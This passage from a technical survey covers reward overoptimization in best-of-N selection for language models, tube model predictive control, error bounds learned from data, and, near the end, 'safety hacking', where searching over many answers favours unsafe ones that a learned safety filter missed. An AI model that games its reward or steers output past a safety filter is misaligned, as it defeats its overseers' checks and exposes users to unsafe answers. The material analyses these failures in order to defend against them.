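The HedgeTune paper states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward changes direction at most once as N increases. This is too strong. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 49% of the time with N = 1, 92% with N = 5, 6% with N = 500 and 63% with N = 10,000, so expected true reward changes direction twice. The claim holds for best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may be common in averages over many questions. Otherwise HedgeTune could choose the wrong turning point, so plotting expected true reward over the whole range of N is worthwhile.

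Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer rule, in which the planner draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. In one test they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy exact except for the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about N = 50 onward, the soft rule with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. At N = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer comes from the misleading 5%, and whenever one does, best-of-N picks an answer from that group.

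They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong. Choosing N or λ well again avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best choice was to ignore it and return a random answer.

Calibration sets one N for all questions, although the true reward can peak at a different N for each. It also requires true rewards for answers like those the system will produce in use, and these are often unavailable.

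### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer looks. Their method, called caution, needs no human labels. It trains a small predictor network on typical answers from the base model to reproduce the output of an inner layer of the reward model. The predictor's error is small for answers like those in its training data and large for unusual ones, so the planner subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward.

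Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
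| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which chi-squared pessimism rarely did in its own tests. Giving the penalty 80% of the weight worked best there, although 60% did almost as well. The full-size predictor had about half the prediction error of a lightweight one, but using it gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (80.2% versus 82.2%), probably because it also predicted unusual answers well.

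On the two harder tests, the planner did best when it returned the most typical answer without using the reward model. Some of the benefit may come from favoring answers in the requested format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the final line that the instructions asked for, which most typical answers include.

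Like a safety filter placed in front of best-of-N, the penalty depends on another learned model, and a large enough search can exploit that model's errors too. The penalty can also lead to rejecting an answer that is unusual because it is better than anything the base model normally writes. GSM8K doesn't test this second problem much, since the base model often solves its questions with ordinary answers.

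## Tube model predictive control: a guarantee against bounded model error

The selection methods for language models aim for a high expected reward. Control engineers often start with a limit that must hold whatever the planner's goal, such as a maximum temperature for a reactor or a wall that a robot must not touch. If they know how large the model's error can be at each step, they can give the planner stricter limits than the real ones. Any plan within the stricter limits keeps the real system within the real limits, however extensively the planner searches. Tube MPC is a practical way to do this.

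### Planning for the worst disturbance

Suppose a model predicts that the next state will be Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the *input* (the control engineer's word for an action), and A and B are known matrices. The real next state is

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

The *disturbance* w is whatever the prediction leaves out, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model. It is unknown in advance but always lies in a known, bounded set W. W is an *uncertainty set*, the set of possibilities for which a guarantee must hold. The state and the input also have limits, for instance on position and motor force.

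The most direct approach is min-max control, which rules out any plan that some disturbance in W could push past a limit, then chooses the plan with the best worst case. *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2004) traces this approach to the 1960s. Researchers could then steer a system into a target region despite disturbances, but at first they didn't know how to keep it there. They solved this by choosing a target region that the system can always stay inside, and tube MPC relies on the same idea.

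The simplest min-max planner looks for one fixed sequence of inputs, which Kerrigan and Maciejowski call too conservative in general. For example, suppose a cart at position x moves according to x⁺ = x + u + w. The input u must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and the position must stay between −1 and 1. If the disturbance is 0.1 at every step, the cart drifts 0.1 further from its planned position each time, so the error reaches 1.0 by step 10. A disturbance of −0.1 at every step causes the same error in the other direction. At step 10, only a planned position of zero keeps the cart within its limits in both cases, and at step 11 no planned position does. A controller would measure the drift and correct it, but a plan with fixed inputs leaves these corrections out.

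*Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (Scokaert and Mayne, 1998) includes the future corrections in the plan, so later inputs can depend on what has happened by then. This removes the difficulty but takes a lot of computation. With a linear model and a convex cost, the planner can consider only disturbances at the corners of W, but it needs an input sequence for every possible series of corners. The cart's disturbance has two corners at each step, −0.1 and 0.1, which gives 1,024 series over 10 steps and more than a million over 20.

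### The tube

Tube MPC avoids this growth by fixing the form of the corrections in advance. The planner computes a *nominal plan*, which consists of inputs ū and the states x̄ that they would produce without any disturbance. The controller then applies

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where K is a matrix that engineers choose before deployment. When the real state drifts away from the plan, the second term pushes it back. Let e = x − x̄ be the error. Subtracting the nominal dynamics, x̄⁺ = Ax̄ + Bū, from the real dynamics gives

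e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w

The planned states and inputs cancel out, so the error depends on the disturbances but not on the plan. Engineers can therefore calculate a bound on the error before the planner chooses a plan.

For the cart, let K be −0.5, so that each correction is half the error in the opposite direction. Then e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If the error is at most 0.2 in size, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so an error that starts between −0.2 and 0.2 never leaves that interval. This interval, R, is a *robust invariant set*, meaning that from any error in the set, every disturbance in W leads to another error in the set. A copy of R around each planned state gives a series of sets called the *tube*, and the real state is always inside it.

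The planned states must stay far enough from the limits to leave room for the errors in R. If X is the set of permitted states, *set subtraction* gives the set X ⊖ R, which contains every state x̄ for which x̄ + e is in X for all errors e in R. For the cart, the planned position can be at most 0.8 in size. Correcting an error of 0.2 takes half that amount of input, or 0.1, so the planned input can be at most 0.4. Planning against stricter limits so that model error can't cause a violation is called *constraint tightening*.

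Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed that if a predictive controller has a permitted plan at the start, suitably tightened limits ensure that it will always have one under every disturbance in W. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, also let the planner choose the nominal plan's starting state, which can differ from the real state as long as the real state lies in the copy of R around it.

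### Why the real system stays within its limits

The error starts in R and, because R is invariant, stays in R after every step. Each planned state is in X ⊖ R, so adding any error in R gives a state in X. Each planned input is in U ⊖ KR, where U is the set of permitted inputs and KR is the set of possible corrections, so adding the correction gives an input in U. The real state and input therefore stay within their limits at every step of the plan.

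An MPC controller replans after each step, so it must also be able to find a new plan every time. A car speeding toward a wall can respect every limit for the next three steps and still have no way to stop in time. Tube MPC prevents this by requiring the nominal plan to end in a *terminal set*, from which a simple, known controller can keep the nominal system within the tightened limits forever. For the car, this set excludes high speeds near the wall. The cart stays where it is when the planned input is zero, so its terminal set can be the whole interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

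With a terminal set, a controller that has a permitted plan now will have one at every later step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. The proof is to construct a new plan by dropping the step just executed from the old plan and adding one step of the terminal controller at the end. This new plan is permitted because the remaining planned states still satisfy the tightened limits, the new final state is in the terminal set, and the real state is still in the tube. The planner can always use this plan if it finds no better one.

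### Tightening the limits step by step

A tube of constant width is wider than it needs to be over the first few steps. If each new plan starts from the observed state, the error starts at zero and takes time to grow. The cart's planner can then use these limits:

| Steps ahead | Largest error | Limit on planned position | Limit on planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
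| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.4125 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Ghaemi, Sun and Kolmanovsky (2008) prove in *Less Conservative Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances* that limits of this kind work from every starting state where the fixed tube works. In their numerical example, the limits also work from some starting states where the fixed tube does not.

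Their controller optimizes only at the start. At each later step, it shifts the old plan forward by one step and corrects it for the latest disturbance. Suppose the plan puts the cart at 0.85 two steps ahead, the highest position permitted there, and a disturbance then raises the cart's position by 0.1. The correction halves this effect to 0.05 by the next step, so the new prediction for that moment is 0.90. This is permitted because the moment is now only one step ahead, where the limit is 0.9. The limit for each later moment also loosens as that moment gets one step closer, by just enough to absorb what is left of the disturbance.

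### More search within the same limits

These proofs don't depend on how well a plan scores. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, prove that the limits hold for the best plan and note that an analogous result holds for any plan that meets the tightened limits. All the plans the planner may choose from are therefore safe, so a stronger search can't select an unsafe one, whether it uses random sampling or gradients. Unlike the bound for best-of-N, this guarantee doesn't depend on how many candidates the planner scores.

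With this approach, a controller can use a learned model without relying on it for safety. In a lecture on *Robust and adaptive MPC*, Richards (2023) describes a controller that predicts the outcome of each plan twice, using a fixed linear model to check the tightened limits and a learned model, which may be a neural network, to compute the cost. If the learned model is wrong, the controller may choose a worse plan, but that plan will still respect the limits. Engineers can retrain the learned model at any time without repeating the safety proof. The guarantee requires the set W to contain the difference between the linear model and reality for every state and input within the limits, including untested ones.

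The tube also limits model exploitation if the true reward function is known. Suppose the cart earns a reward equal to its position. The real position is always within 0.2 of the planned one, so the planner overestimates the reward by at most 0.2 per step, no matter how it searches.

The planner has to treat the tightened limits as absolute. Many of the learned planners for robots instead turn limits into penalties in the score, which a high enough predicted reward can outweigh. It is less of a problem if the search runs out of time before it finds a permitted plan because, as Richards points out, the controller can fall back on the plan it already has.

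### When the disturbance is larger than the bound

Suppose the disturbance on the cart can reach 0.15, but its engineers still believe the maximum is 0.1. The error can then reach 0.15/(1 − 0.5), or 0.3. If the objective is to move the cart as far right as possible, the planner holds the planned position at 0.8. A steady disturbance of 0.15 moves the real cart to 0.95 after one step and 1.025 after two, past the limit, and eventually toward 1.1. Recursive feasibility also fails, because at 1.025 no planned position of 0.8 or less is within 0.2 of the cart, which leaves the planner with no permitted plan.

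A planner with no reason to go beyond 0.6 would have kept the cart below 0.9 and never revealed the mistake. When the bound is false, the strength of the search matters again. A weak search might happen to stop at 0.7, where even an error of 0.3 is harmless, while a thorough one would reach 0.8.

Optimizers often plan right up to a limit because the quantities people want more of, such as speed or output, usually keep increasing until they reach one. If the score is linear in the planned states and inputs, some best plan always lies on the boundary of what the limits permit. A planner stays away from the boundary only if the score peaks somewhere inside it, as it does when the goal is to hold a set temperature. In a lecture on robust MPC, Lucia (2025) compares a polymer reactor controller that tracks set values with one that maximizes production. Maximizing production favors running the reactor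 as close to its limits as possible much more strongly than tracking does.

Testing may not reveal the problem quickly. If the disturbances are random, independent and spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15, a cart with a planned position of 0.8 crosses the limit on only about 1.3% of steps, because several large disturbances must occur close together. Errors in a learned model are worse than this noise because they tend to be the same whenever the system is in the same state, so a planner that keeps the system at the limit repeats the same error at every step.

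### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Even with a correct bound, tube MPC guarantees only the limits that engineers have specified. A planner with a flawed reward model can pursue the wrong goal while respecting every limit. For example, a robot could carry the wrong box across a warehouse without hitting a wall. Reward overoptimization can still happen inside the tightened limits, and searching harder can still make it worse. The limits can also be wrong. If the wall is at 0.9 but the engineers specified 1, the cart can hit it even though the proof is valid.

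The proof also assumes that w includes every source of error between the prediction and the real system. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026), which is about aiming a device on a pivoting mount, proves that the next state will respect the limits if the error model is complete, the sensors measure the state exactly, and the planner has a permitted plan. It adds that learned estimates of the disturbance do not by themselves show that the error model is complete for the physical device. Sensor error, for example, would need its own bound.

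Some disturbances, such as normally distributed ones, have no maximum size, so no bounded tube can contain the state with certainty. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) handles such disturbances by guaranteeing only with a stated probability that the state stays within its limits. The input limits always hold, because the controller chooses the input.

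### How much room the tube takes up

A guarantee against every possible series of disturbances can greatly restrict the planner. In a numerical example from Raković and Mayne, a system's position and velocity have upper limits of 1.85 and 2, and the disturbance can be as large as 0.5 in each. They used an optimization to choose corrections that keep the tube small. Even so, the error can reach 0.925 in position and 1.0 in velocity, so the planner can use only half of each limit. It must also leave more than a third of the input range for the corrections.

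If W is too large, the planner has no room to act. When disturbances can reach 0.5, the cart's error can reach 1.0, and the corrections need the entire input range. The planner can then only stay at zero, and with a larger bound it has no permitted plan. Engineers can see this failure before deployment, but it gives them a reason to prefer a small W. If W is too small, the guarantee is false, and the design calculations don't reveal it.

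Better corrections leave the plan more room. If the cart cancels the whole error instead of half of it, the error never exceeds 0.1, so the planned position can go up to 0.9. The planned input can still go up to 0.4. Most systems can't cancel an error in a single step, though, and strong corrections also amplify sensor noise. In *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control*, Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues (2010) let the planner choose the tube's size at each step along with the plan, instead of using one width throughout.

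The other way to gain room is to learn more about the disturbance. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (Zuliani, Balta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that shrinks the uncertainty set as a system repeats the same task and collects data. The tube is narrow near trajectories the system has already followed and widens as the plan moves away from them. Like the anchored robot planners, the method therefore favors plans near the data, but it also has a proven margin if its assumptions about the unknown dynamics are correct.

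### Nonlinear and high-dimensional systems

In a linear system, one tube works for every plan because the plan cancels out of the equation for the error. In a nonlinear system the plan stays in the equation, so the size of the error depends on where the plan goes and how fast. For example, a steering correction that brings a slow car back into its lane may make a fast car skid.

*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) assumes a bound on how far the real error dynamics can depart from linear ones, and makes the invariant set large enough to absorb both this difference and the disturbance. With this assumption, the proof that the state respects its limits takes one line, as in the linear case. The hard part is finding a bound that is true and still small enough to leave the planner room. In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive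 Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), where the model comes from data, the bound on the disturbance grows with the size of the commands the controller may give, so allowing larger commands requires a wider tube.

In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025), the planner optimizes the corrections together with the nominal plan each time it replans, rather than fixing them in advance, so they can suit the part of the state space that the plan passes through. The limits hold for every disturbance up to a known size. The method requires dynamics that are twice continuously differentiable, which excludes sudden changes such as a robot's hand hitting a table.

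The smallest invariant set is hard to compute in high dimensions, even for linear systems. Engineers compute it by adding up the effects of disturbances from one step ago, two steps ago and so on, and the shape can gain faces with each addition. Even a simple box in 50 dimensions has about a quadrillion corners. Engineers can use a simpler shape that contains the exact set, but the extra volume tightens the planner's constraints.

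World models that predict from camera images have both problems. Their dynamics are nonlinear and their states are long vectors. The individual numbers in these vectors usually have no clear physical meaning, so even a limit such as "stay off the wall" is hard to write down. Contact makes it even harder to find a useful bound, because W would have to include the difference in outcome between touching a block and just missing it.

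## Predictive control with error bounds estimated from data

Tube MPC's guarantee depends on a bound on the model's error. Engineers seldom know this bound in advance and usually have to estimate it from data. An estimated bound holds only with some probability, called its confidence level. A bound that holds for most plans can still fail for the plan that a search picks.

### One model to choose the plan and another to check it

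Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, worked out the two-model design from Richards's lecture, in which the controller uses a learned model to compute each plan's cost and a fixed linear model to check its safety. They write the real next state as Ax + Bu + g(x, u), where the linear part is known and g is the unknown remainder. The values of g lie in a known set W for every permitted state x and input u. The learned model adds an estimate of g to the linear part, and the controller can update this estimate after every step.

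Aswani and colleagues tighten the linear model's limits to account for W, as in tube MPC. If the controller has a permitted plan at the start, the system stays within its real limits from then on. The proof uses neither the learned estimate nor the cost function, so errors in either can make the plan worse but not unsafe.

Consider again the cart from the tube example, whose position must stay between −1 and 1 and whose disturbance is at most 0.1. The cart is at 0.5 and should move to 0.7, so the right input is 0.2. Suppose a badly trained model predicts that the cart will also roll back by 1. The planner then chooses the largest push allowed. The linear model's predicted position one step ahead must stay within the tightened limit of 0.9, so this push is 0.4. The cart ends up between 0.8 and 1.0, so it misses the target but stays within the original limit.

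Aswani and colleagues give two reasons to keep using the linear model for the check after the learned model has improved. First, limits based on a learned model are wrong whenever that model is wrong. Second, without separate evidence that the learned model is more accurate, using it increases the worst-case error. If the linear model is off by at most 0.1 and the learned correction can be as large as 0.05 in either direction, the corrected model could be off by 0.15. The drawback of keeping the linear model is that the safety margin never shrinks, however much the controller learns.

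The design still needs W. If g is continuous, a bounded W exists because the permitted states and inputs are bounded, but this doesn't tell us how large W must be. Aswani and colleagues suggest computing it from the errors that remain after fitting the model, but those errors are known only for the states and inputs that were tested.

### Safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, separate safety from planning altogether. Their *safety filter* takes an input proposed by any controller, which could be a neural network or a human driver, and changes it as little as needed to keep a safe backup plan available. At each step, the filter does the following:

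1. It searches for a backup plan that stays within the tightened limits and ends in a region where a known controller is safe forever. Among such plans, it picks one whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed input.
2. If it finds a plan, it applies the first input and stores the rest.
3. If it finds none, it applies the next input of the stored plan, corrected for the latest disturbance.
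4. If the stored plan has run out, it switches to the known safe controller.

When the cart is at 0.7, the filter leaves a proposed input of 0.1 unchanged but reduces one of 0.4 to 0.2, because anything larger could take the cart past 1 after a disturbance of 0.1. The proof holds for any sequence of proposed inputs, so even a planner that heavily exploits errors in its learned model can't push the system past its limits, provided the bound on the disturbance is correct.

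A filter that doesn't take the task into account can still ruin performance. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp et al., 2019) gives an example in which a system at position 0 can move one step left, stay, or move one step right. Position −1 has a reward of 2 but is unsafe, position 1 has a reward of 1, and all other positions have no reward. A planner that ignores the safety limit proposes moving left. The filter replaces this with the closest safe action, which is to stay, so the system stays at 0 forever, although moving right is safe and earns a reward.

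Koller and colleagues avoid this by having the planner search for two plans that share their first action. A short plan returns the system to a safe region, and a longer one aims to do the task well. The planner picks the best first action from which a safe return exists. The two plans can differ in length. In their race car example, emergency braking takes less foresight than deciding how to drive through a turn.

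### Confidence regions from a Gaussian process

Koller and colleagues also replace the fixed set W with a bound learned from data. They use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both an estimate μ of the unknown error g and a standard deviation σ for every state and input. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. For each component of the state, the bound is

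|g(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β·σ(x, u), with β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

B is an upper limit on the complexity of g, λ is the scale of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about g. With probability at least 1−δ, the bound holds for all permitted states and inputs at once.

The planner uses the bound to compute an ellipsoid that contains the next state, then another that contains every state reachable from the first, and so on. All the ellipsoids for the return plan must lie within the limits, and the last must lie in the safe region, where a backup controller is known to work. The probability that the system ever violates a limit is then at most δ. The ellipsoids grow faster where data are scarce, so the planner has fewer plans to choose from there.

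A guarantee for the whole running time is stronger than the more common guarantee for each time step. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) extends the safety filter to unbounded noise and requires the limits to hold with a chosen probability at each step. At 99%, the system can still violate a limit an average of 10 times in 1,000 steps.

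Koller and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated cart that has to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of a rail. They compared it with a planner that restricts the probability of a violation only approximately and has no return plan. Each version ran eight episodes, and they repeated this six times. The costs are from the last episode and average only the successful runs:

| Steps planned for the task | Failures, no return plan | Cost | Failures, with return plan | Cost |
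|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

Preventing the failures raised the cost by only 7% with 15 steps, but by much more with fewer steps. The planner without a return plan seems to have failed at five steps because it didn't plan far enough ahead to predict a crash, and at 15 because it sometimes found no permitted plan and had nothing to fall back on.

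The absence of failures isn't a test of the theorem, though. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments because the formula can give very cautious values. If the Gaussian process describes g correctly, two standard deviations contain the true value about 95% of the time at any one point chosen in advance, which is much weaker than a bound for all points at once. The ellipsoids overestimate the reachable states, which may have compensated for the weaker bound. The formula also requires B, which engineers can't determine from the data because a function can be smooth wherever they measured it and change sharply somewhere else.

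### Learning parameters and disturbances

When the dynamics are linear, a few unknown numbers determine the model's error, so it is much easier to bound the error for all states and inputs. *Set-membership estimation* keeps every value of these numbers that is consistent with the data. Suppose the cart moves by b·u plus a disturbance of at most 0.1, and b is unknown. An input of 0.5 moves the cart by 0.47, so b must be between 0.74 and 1.14. The same input then moves it by 0.56, so b must also be between 0.92 and 1.32. Only values from 0.92 to 1.14 are consistent with both observations, and the true value must be among them if the bound on the disturbance is correct.

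Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* that controllers of this kind usually need an initial parameter set that engineers already know contains the true parameters. They obtain this set from data instead. Their controller estimates A and B by least squares and computes a radius around the estimate that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements. With probability at least 1−δ, the true parameters stay inside the controller's sets at every time step after deployment.

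The planner then uses a homothetic tube, whose size is adjustable. If the parameter error is at most r, the prediction error is at most r times the combined size of the state and input, plus the disturbance. Plans with large states or inputs therefore need a wider tube. With the same probability 1−δ, a permitted plan always exists and the system always stays within its limits.

This guarantee requires linear dynamics, independent random disturbances with a known maximum, and enough data before deployment. The controller must also add small random inputs to keep the data informative. The formula for the radius includes the size of the true parameters, so engineers still need to know an upper limit on that size in advance. The experimental evidence is thin. In one simulated example with an unstable system, the controller met all the constraints, but Lei and colleagues didn't compare its cost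 with that of any other controller.

Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, consider the opposite case, in which A and B are known but the disturbance set is not. They start from a set that is certainly large enough and shrink it to fit the disturbances observed so far. If the system has n state variables and the original set has v faces, they need about

(1.58/ε) × (n + v + ln(1/δ))

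observations to conclude, with confidence level 1−δ, that a new disturbance falls outside the learned set with probability at most ε. The set can grow later if the controller observes a larger disturbance.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car at a set distance. At a confidence level of 95%, ε was 17.4% with 100 observations, 1.7% with 1,000 and 0.17% with 10,000. In 100 simulations at each sample size, the controller always found a permitted plan. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker. The chance that 100 disturbances in a row all stay inside the learned set is at least 17% with 1,000 observations and at least 84% with 10,000.

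The smaller set permits more plans. From two starting states near the edge of what is possible, ordinary tube MPC with the original set had no permitted plan, while the learned version completed the task. The learned version took 0.24 seconds per decision, compared with 0.03 for ordinary tube MPC. The experiment doesn't compare operating costs.

### Margins from held-out prediction errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from past errors, without assuming that the dynamics are linear or smooth. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to heating a simulated four-story apartment building. The controller adjusts the thermostats every 15 minutes to keep the electricity bill low, and each of eight zones must stay between 19 and 24 °C.

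To calibrate the margins, they run a learned dynamics model on recorded stretches of operation held out from its training data, using the recorded thermostat settings. For each number of steps ahead, they find the largest error among the eight temperatures in each stretch. With 999 stretches and a 99% confidence level, the margin is the 990th smallest of these errors. The controller then moves both temperature limits inward by this amount.

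The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that a new case is like another random draw from the same pool as the recorded ones. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the recorded errors, so it exceeds the 990th smallest of 999 recorded errors at most 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested three controllers in a cold January week, with settings that deliberately pushed them toward the temperature limits. One was an MPC planner that searches at each step. The other two were neural network policies trained beforehand, either in a fixed dynamics model or together with the model. They measured violations in degrees multiplied by hours:

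| Controller | Violation without margins | Violation with margins | Bill without margins | Bill with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC planner | 15.3 | 0.09 | €223 | €229 |
| Policy, fixed model | 55.4 | 0 | €197 | €247 |
| Policy, trained with its model | 277.1 | 0 | €200 | €249 |

The margins removed nearly all the violations. They raised the bill by 3% under the planner and by about 25% under the policies. The planner could exceed the tightened limits at a penalty, which may explain the remaining violation.

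Margins this large leave only a narrow range of permitted temperatures. The MPC planner's margin grew from 1.12 °C at 15 minutes ahead to 2.35 °C at one hour, where the planner had to aim for a temperature between 21.35 and 21.65 °C. Among 80 versions of the policy trained with its model, 76 had some permitted temperature at every step when planning one hour ahead, but only 4 did when planning two hours ahead.

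The formal guarantee also covers only the next 15 minutes. Xu and colleagues obtain it by running the finished policy on new cases and counting how often its first predicted step stays within the tightened limits. They then subtract an allowance for sampling error and another 1% for cases where the margin is too small. The median guarantee for the policies trained with their models was 81.4%, which would allow violations in about 125 of the 672 steps in a week. For the policies trained in a fixed model, it was zero, even though one of them had no violations in the test.

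### When the search picks the plan

The building's margins come from recorded thermostat settings, but the planner chooses its own settings. The margins are a *typical-plan bound*, which holds with the stated probability for a plan drawn the same way as the calibration data. An *all-plan bound* holds for every plan at once with the stated probability.

Suppose a bound holds for 95% of plans drawn at random. If a search evaluates 100 such plans and the bound's failures are independent across plans, the probability that it fails for at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The probability that it fails for the chosen plan is still 5% if the plans' scores are unrelated to the failures, but it rises to 99.4% if plans for which the bound fails always score higher than the rest.

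A planner that minimizes money or time is likely to choose plans that violate a constraint the model predicts they will meet. In the building, the easiest way to lower the bill is to heat less. If the model overestimates the temperature under some plan, that plan appears to keep the rooms above 19 °C with less heating than they need, so it looks cheaper than the best plan with an accurate prediction. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, with the error in a constraint instead of the score.

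A simple correction for best-of-N is to raise the confidence level of each plan's error bound. The bound is at most N times as likely to fail for the chosen plan as for a random one, so 99.95% confidence for each plan gives at least 95% for the best of 100. If the errors are normally distributed and matter in both directions, this raises the margin from 1.96 to 3.48 standard deviations. Even for 9,000 plans, the margin is only 4.54.

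Conformal margins need far more data for the same correction, because they are calculated by ranking observed errors. A confidence level of 95% requires at least 19 recorded stretches, 99.95% requires 1,999, and the level needed for 9,000 plans requires about 180,000. The correction also fails for the cross-entropy method and gradient search, which use the model's predictions to generate new plans, so the plans no longer come from the distribution that produced the calibration data.

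The methods differ in what their stated probability refers to:

| Method | What the probability refers to | Does the bound hold for any plan the search picks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, β from the formula | The error at all states and inputs at once | Yes, if g is no more complex than assumed |
| Gaussian process, β fixed at 2 | The error at one point chosen in advance | Not guaranteed |
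| Set-membership estimation | Nothing, since the result is certain under its assumptions | Yes, if the dynamics are linear and the disturbance bound is correct |
| Least-squares parameter set | The true parameters at all times | Yes, if the dynamics are linear |
| Learned disturbance set | The next disturbance | Yes, if disturbances don't depend on the plan |
| Conformal margins | A new case like the recorded ones | No |

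The learned disturbance set relies on disturbances being independent of the plan and of each other over time. The plan doesn't affect the wind, but if the disturbance includes model error, it depends on the state and input, so the planner can steer toward plans where that error is large. Independence over time is also doubtful. In the car-following example, the disturbance includes the acceleration of the car in front, and a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for several steps.

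The probabilistic filter by Wabersich and colleagues assumes an error bound that holds for all plans. With a given probability, the model error must stay in a known set for all times, states and inputs. They note that computing such a set for a nonlinear system typically means solving a hard optimization problem, which can be approximated by checking a grid of points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a grid is impractical for a world model that represents images as long vectors.

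A bound that covers all plans with 95% confidence can still fail, because there is a 5% chance that the collected data are misleading. In that case, the bound is false for every robot that uses the model, and a thorough search may find the same errors repeatedly. Otherwise, no search can cause a violation. Running thousands of plans with one trained model is therefore weak evidence of how often the training procedure produces a false bound.

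Engineers who can't get an error bound that holds for every plan could calibrate on the plans that the search chooses. They would run the planner in many situations, execute its plans, and set the margin from the resulting errors. This accounts for the effect of selection, but only for that planner. Changing the margin or enlarging the search changes which plans the planner chooses, so the engineers would have to fix the margin and the search size before collecting the final data.

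*A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) combines a learned error set with an extra margin that the controller adjusts while it operates, to keep the long-run rate of violations at a chosen target. The violations come from plans that the controller has chosen, so the margin can respond to errors that the search has exploited. But the controller has to violate limits before it can detect that its margin is too small, which may be acceptable for room temperatures but not for a car approaching a wall.

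## Choosing the best answer that passes a learned safety filter

Error margins estimated from ordinary plans can be too small for the plans a search picks, and the safety filters that companies use with language models have the same weakness. Such a filter is usually another language model, trained to judge whether a text is safe. Unlike the safety filters in control engineering, it has no backup plan and no proven error bound. If the system also uses best-of-N, it picks the answer that the reward model scores highest among those that pass the filter, including any unsafe ones the filter missed.

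In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze the combination of a reward model and a learned safety filter. A language model draws N answers to a prompt. The filter gives each answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and removes those below a threshold b. The system returns the remaining answer that the reward model scores highest, or doesn't answer if none remain. They call it *safety hacking* when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

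### How selection favors the filter's mistakes

An unsafe answer reaches the user only if it passes the filter and the reward model scores it above every safe answer that also passes. Sampling more answers (a larger N) makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes, but it also adds safe answers that compete with it. If reward scores were unrelated to safety, these effects would cancel, and the system would return an unsafe answer as often as a random choice among the answers that pass, regardless of N.

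The problem is much worse if the unsafe answers that pass the filter outscore all the safe ones. Suppose 1% of the model's samples are unsafe answers of this kind. The system returns one whenever the N samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or about 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 500.

When the scores overlap, Wachi and colleagues bound the probability of safety hacking using any reward score as a cutoff. If at least one admitted unsafe answer scores above the cutoff and no admitted safe answer does, the system must return an unsafe answer, so the probability of safety hacking is at least the probability of this event. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" gives an event in which the system must return a safe answer, so the probability of safety hacking is at most one minus the probability of that second event.

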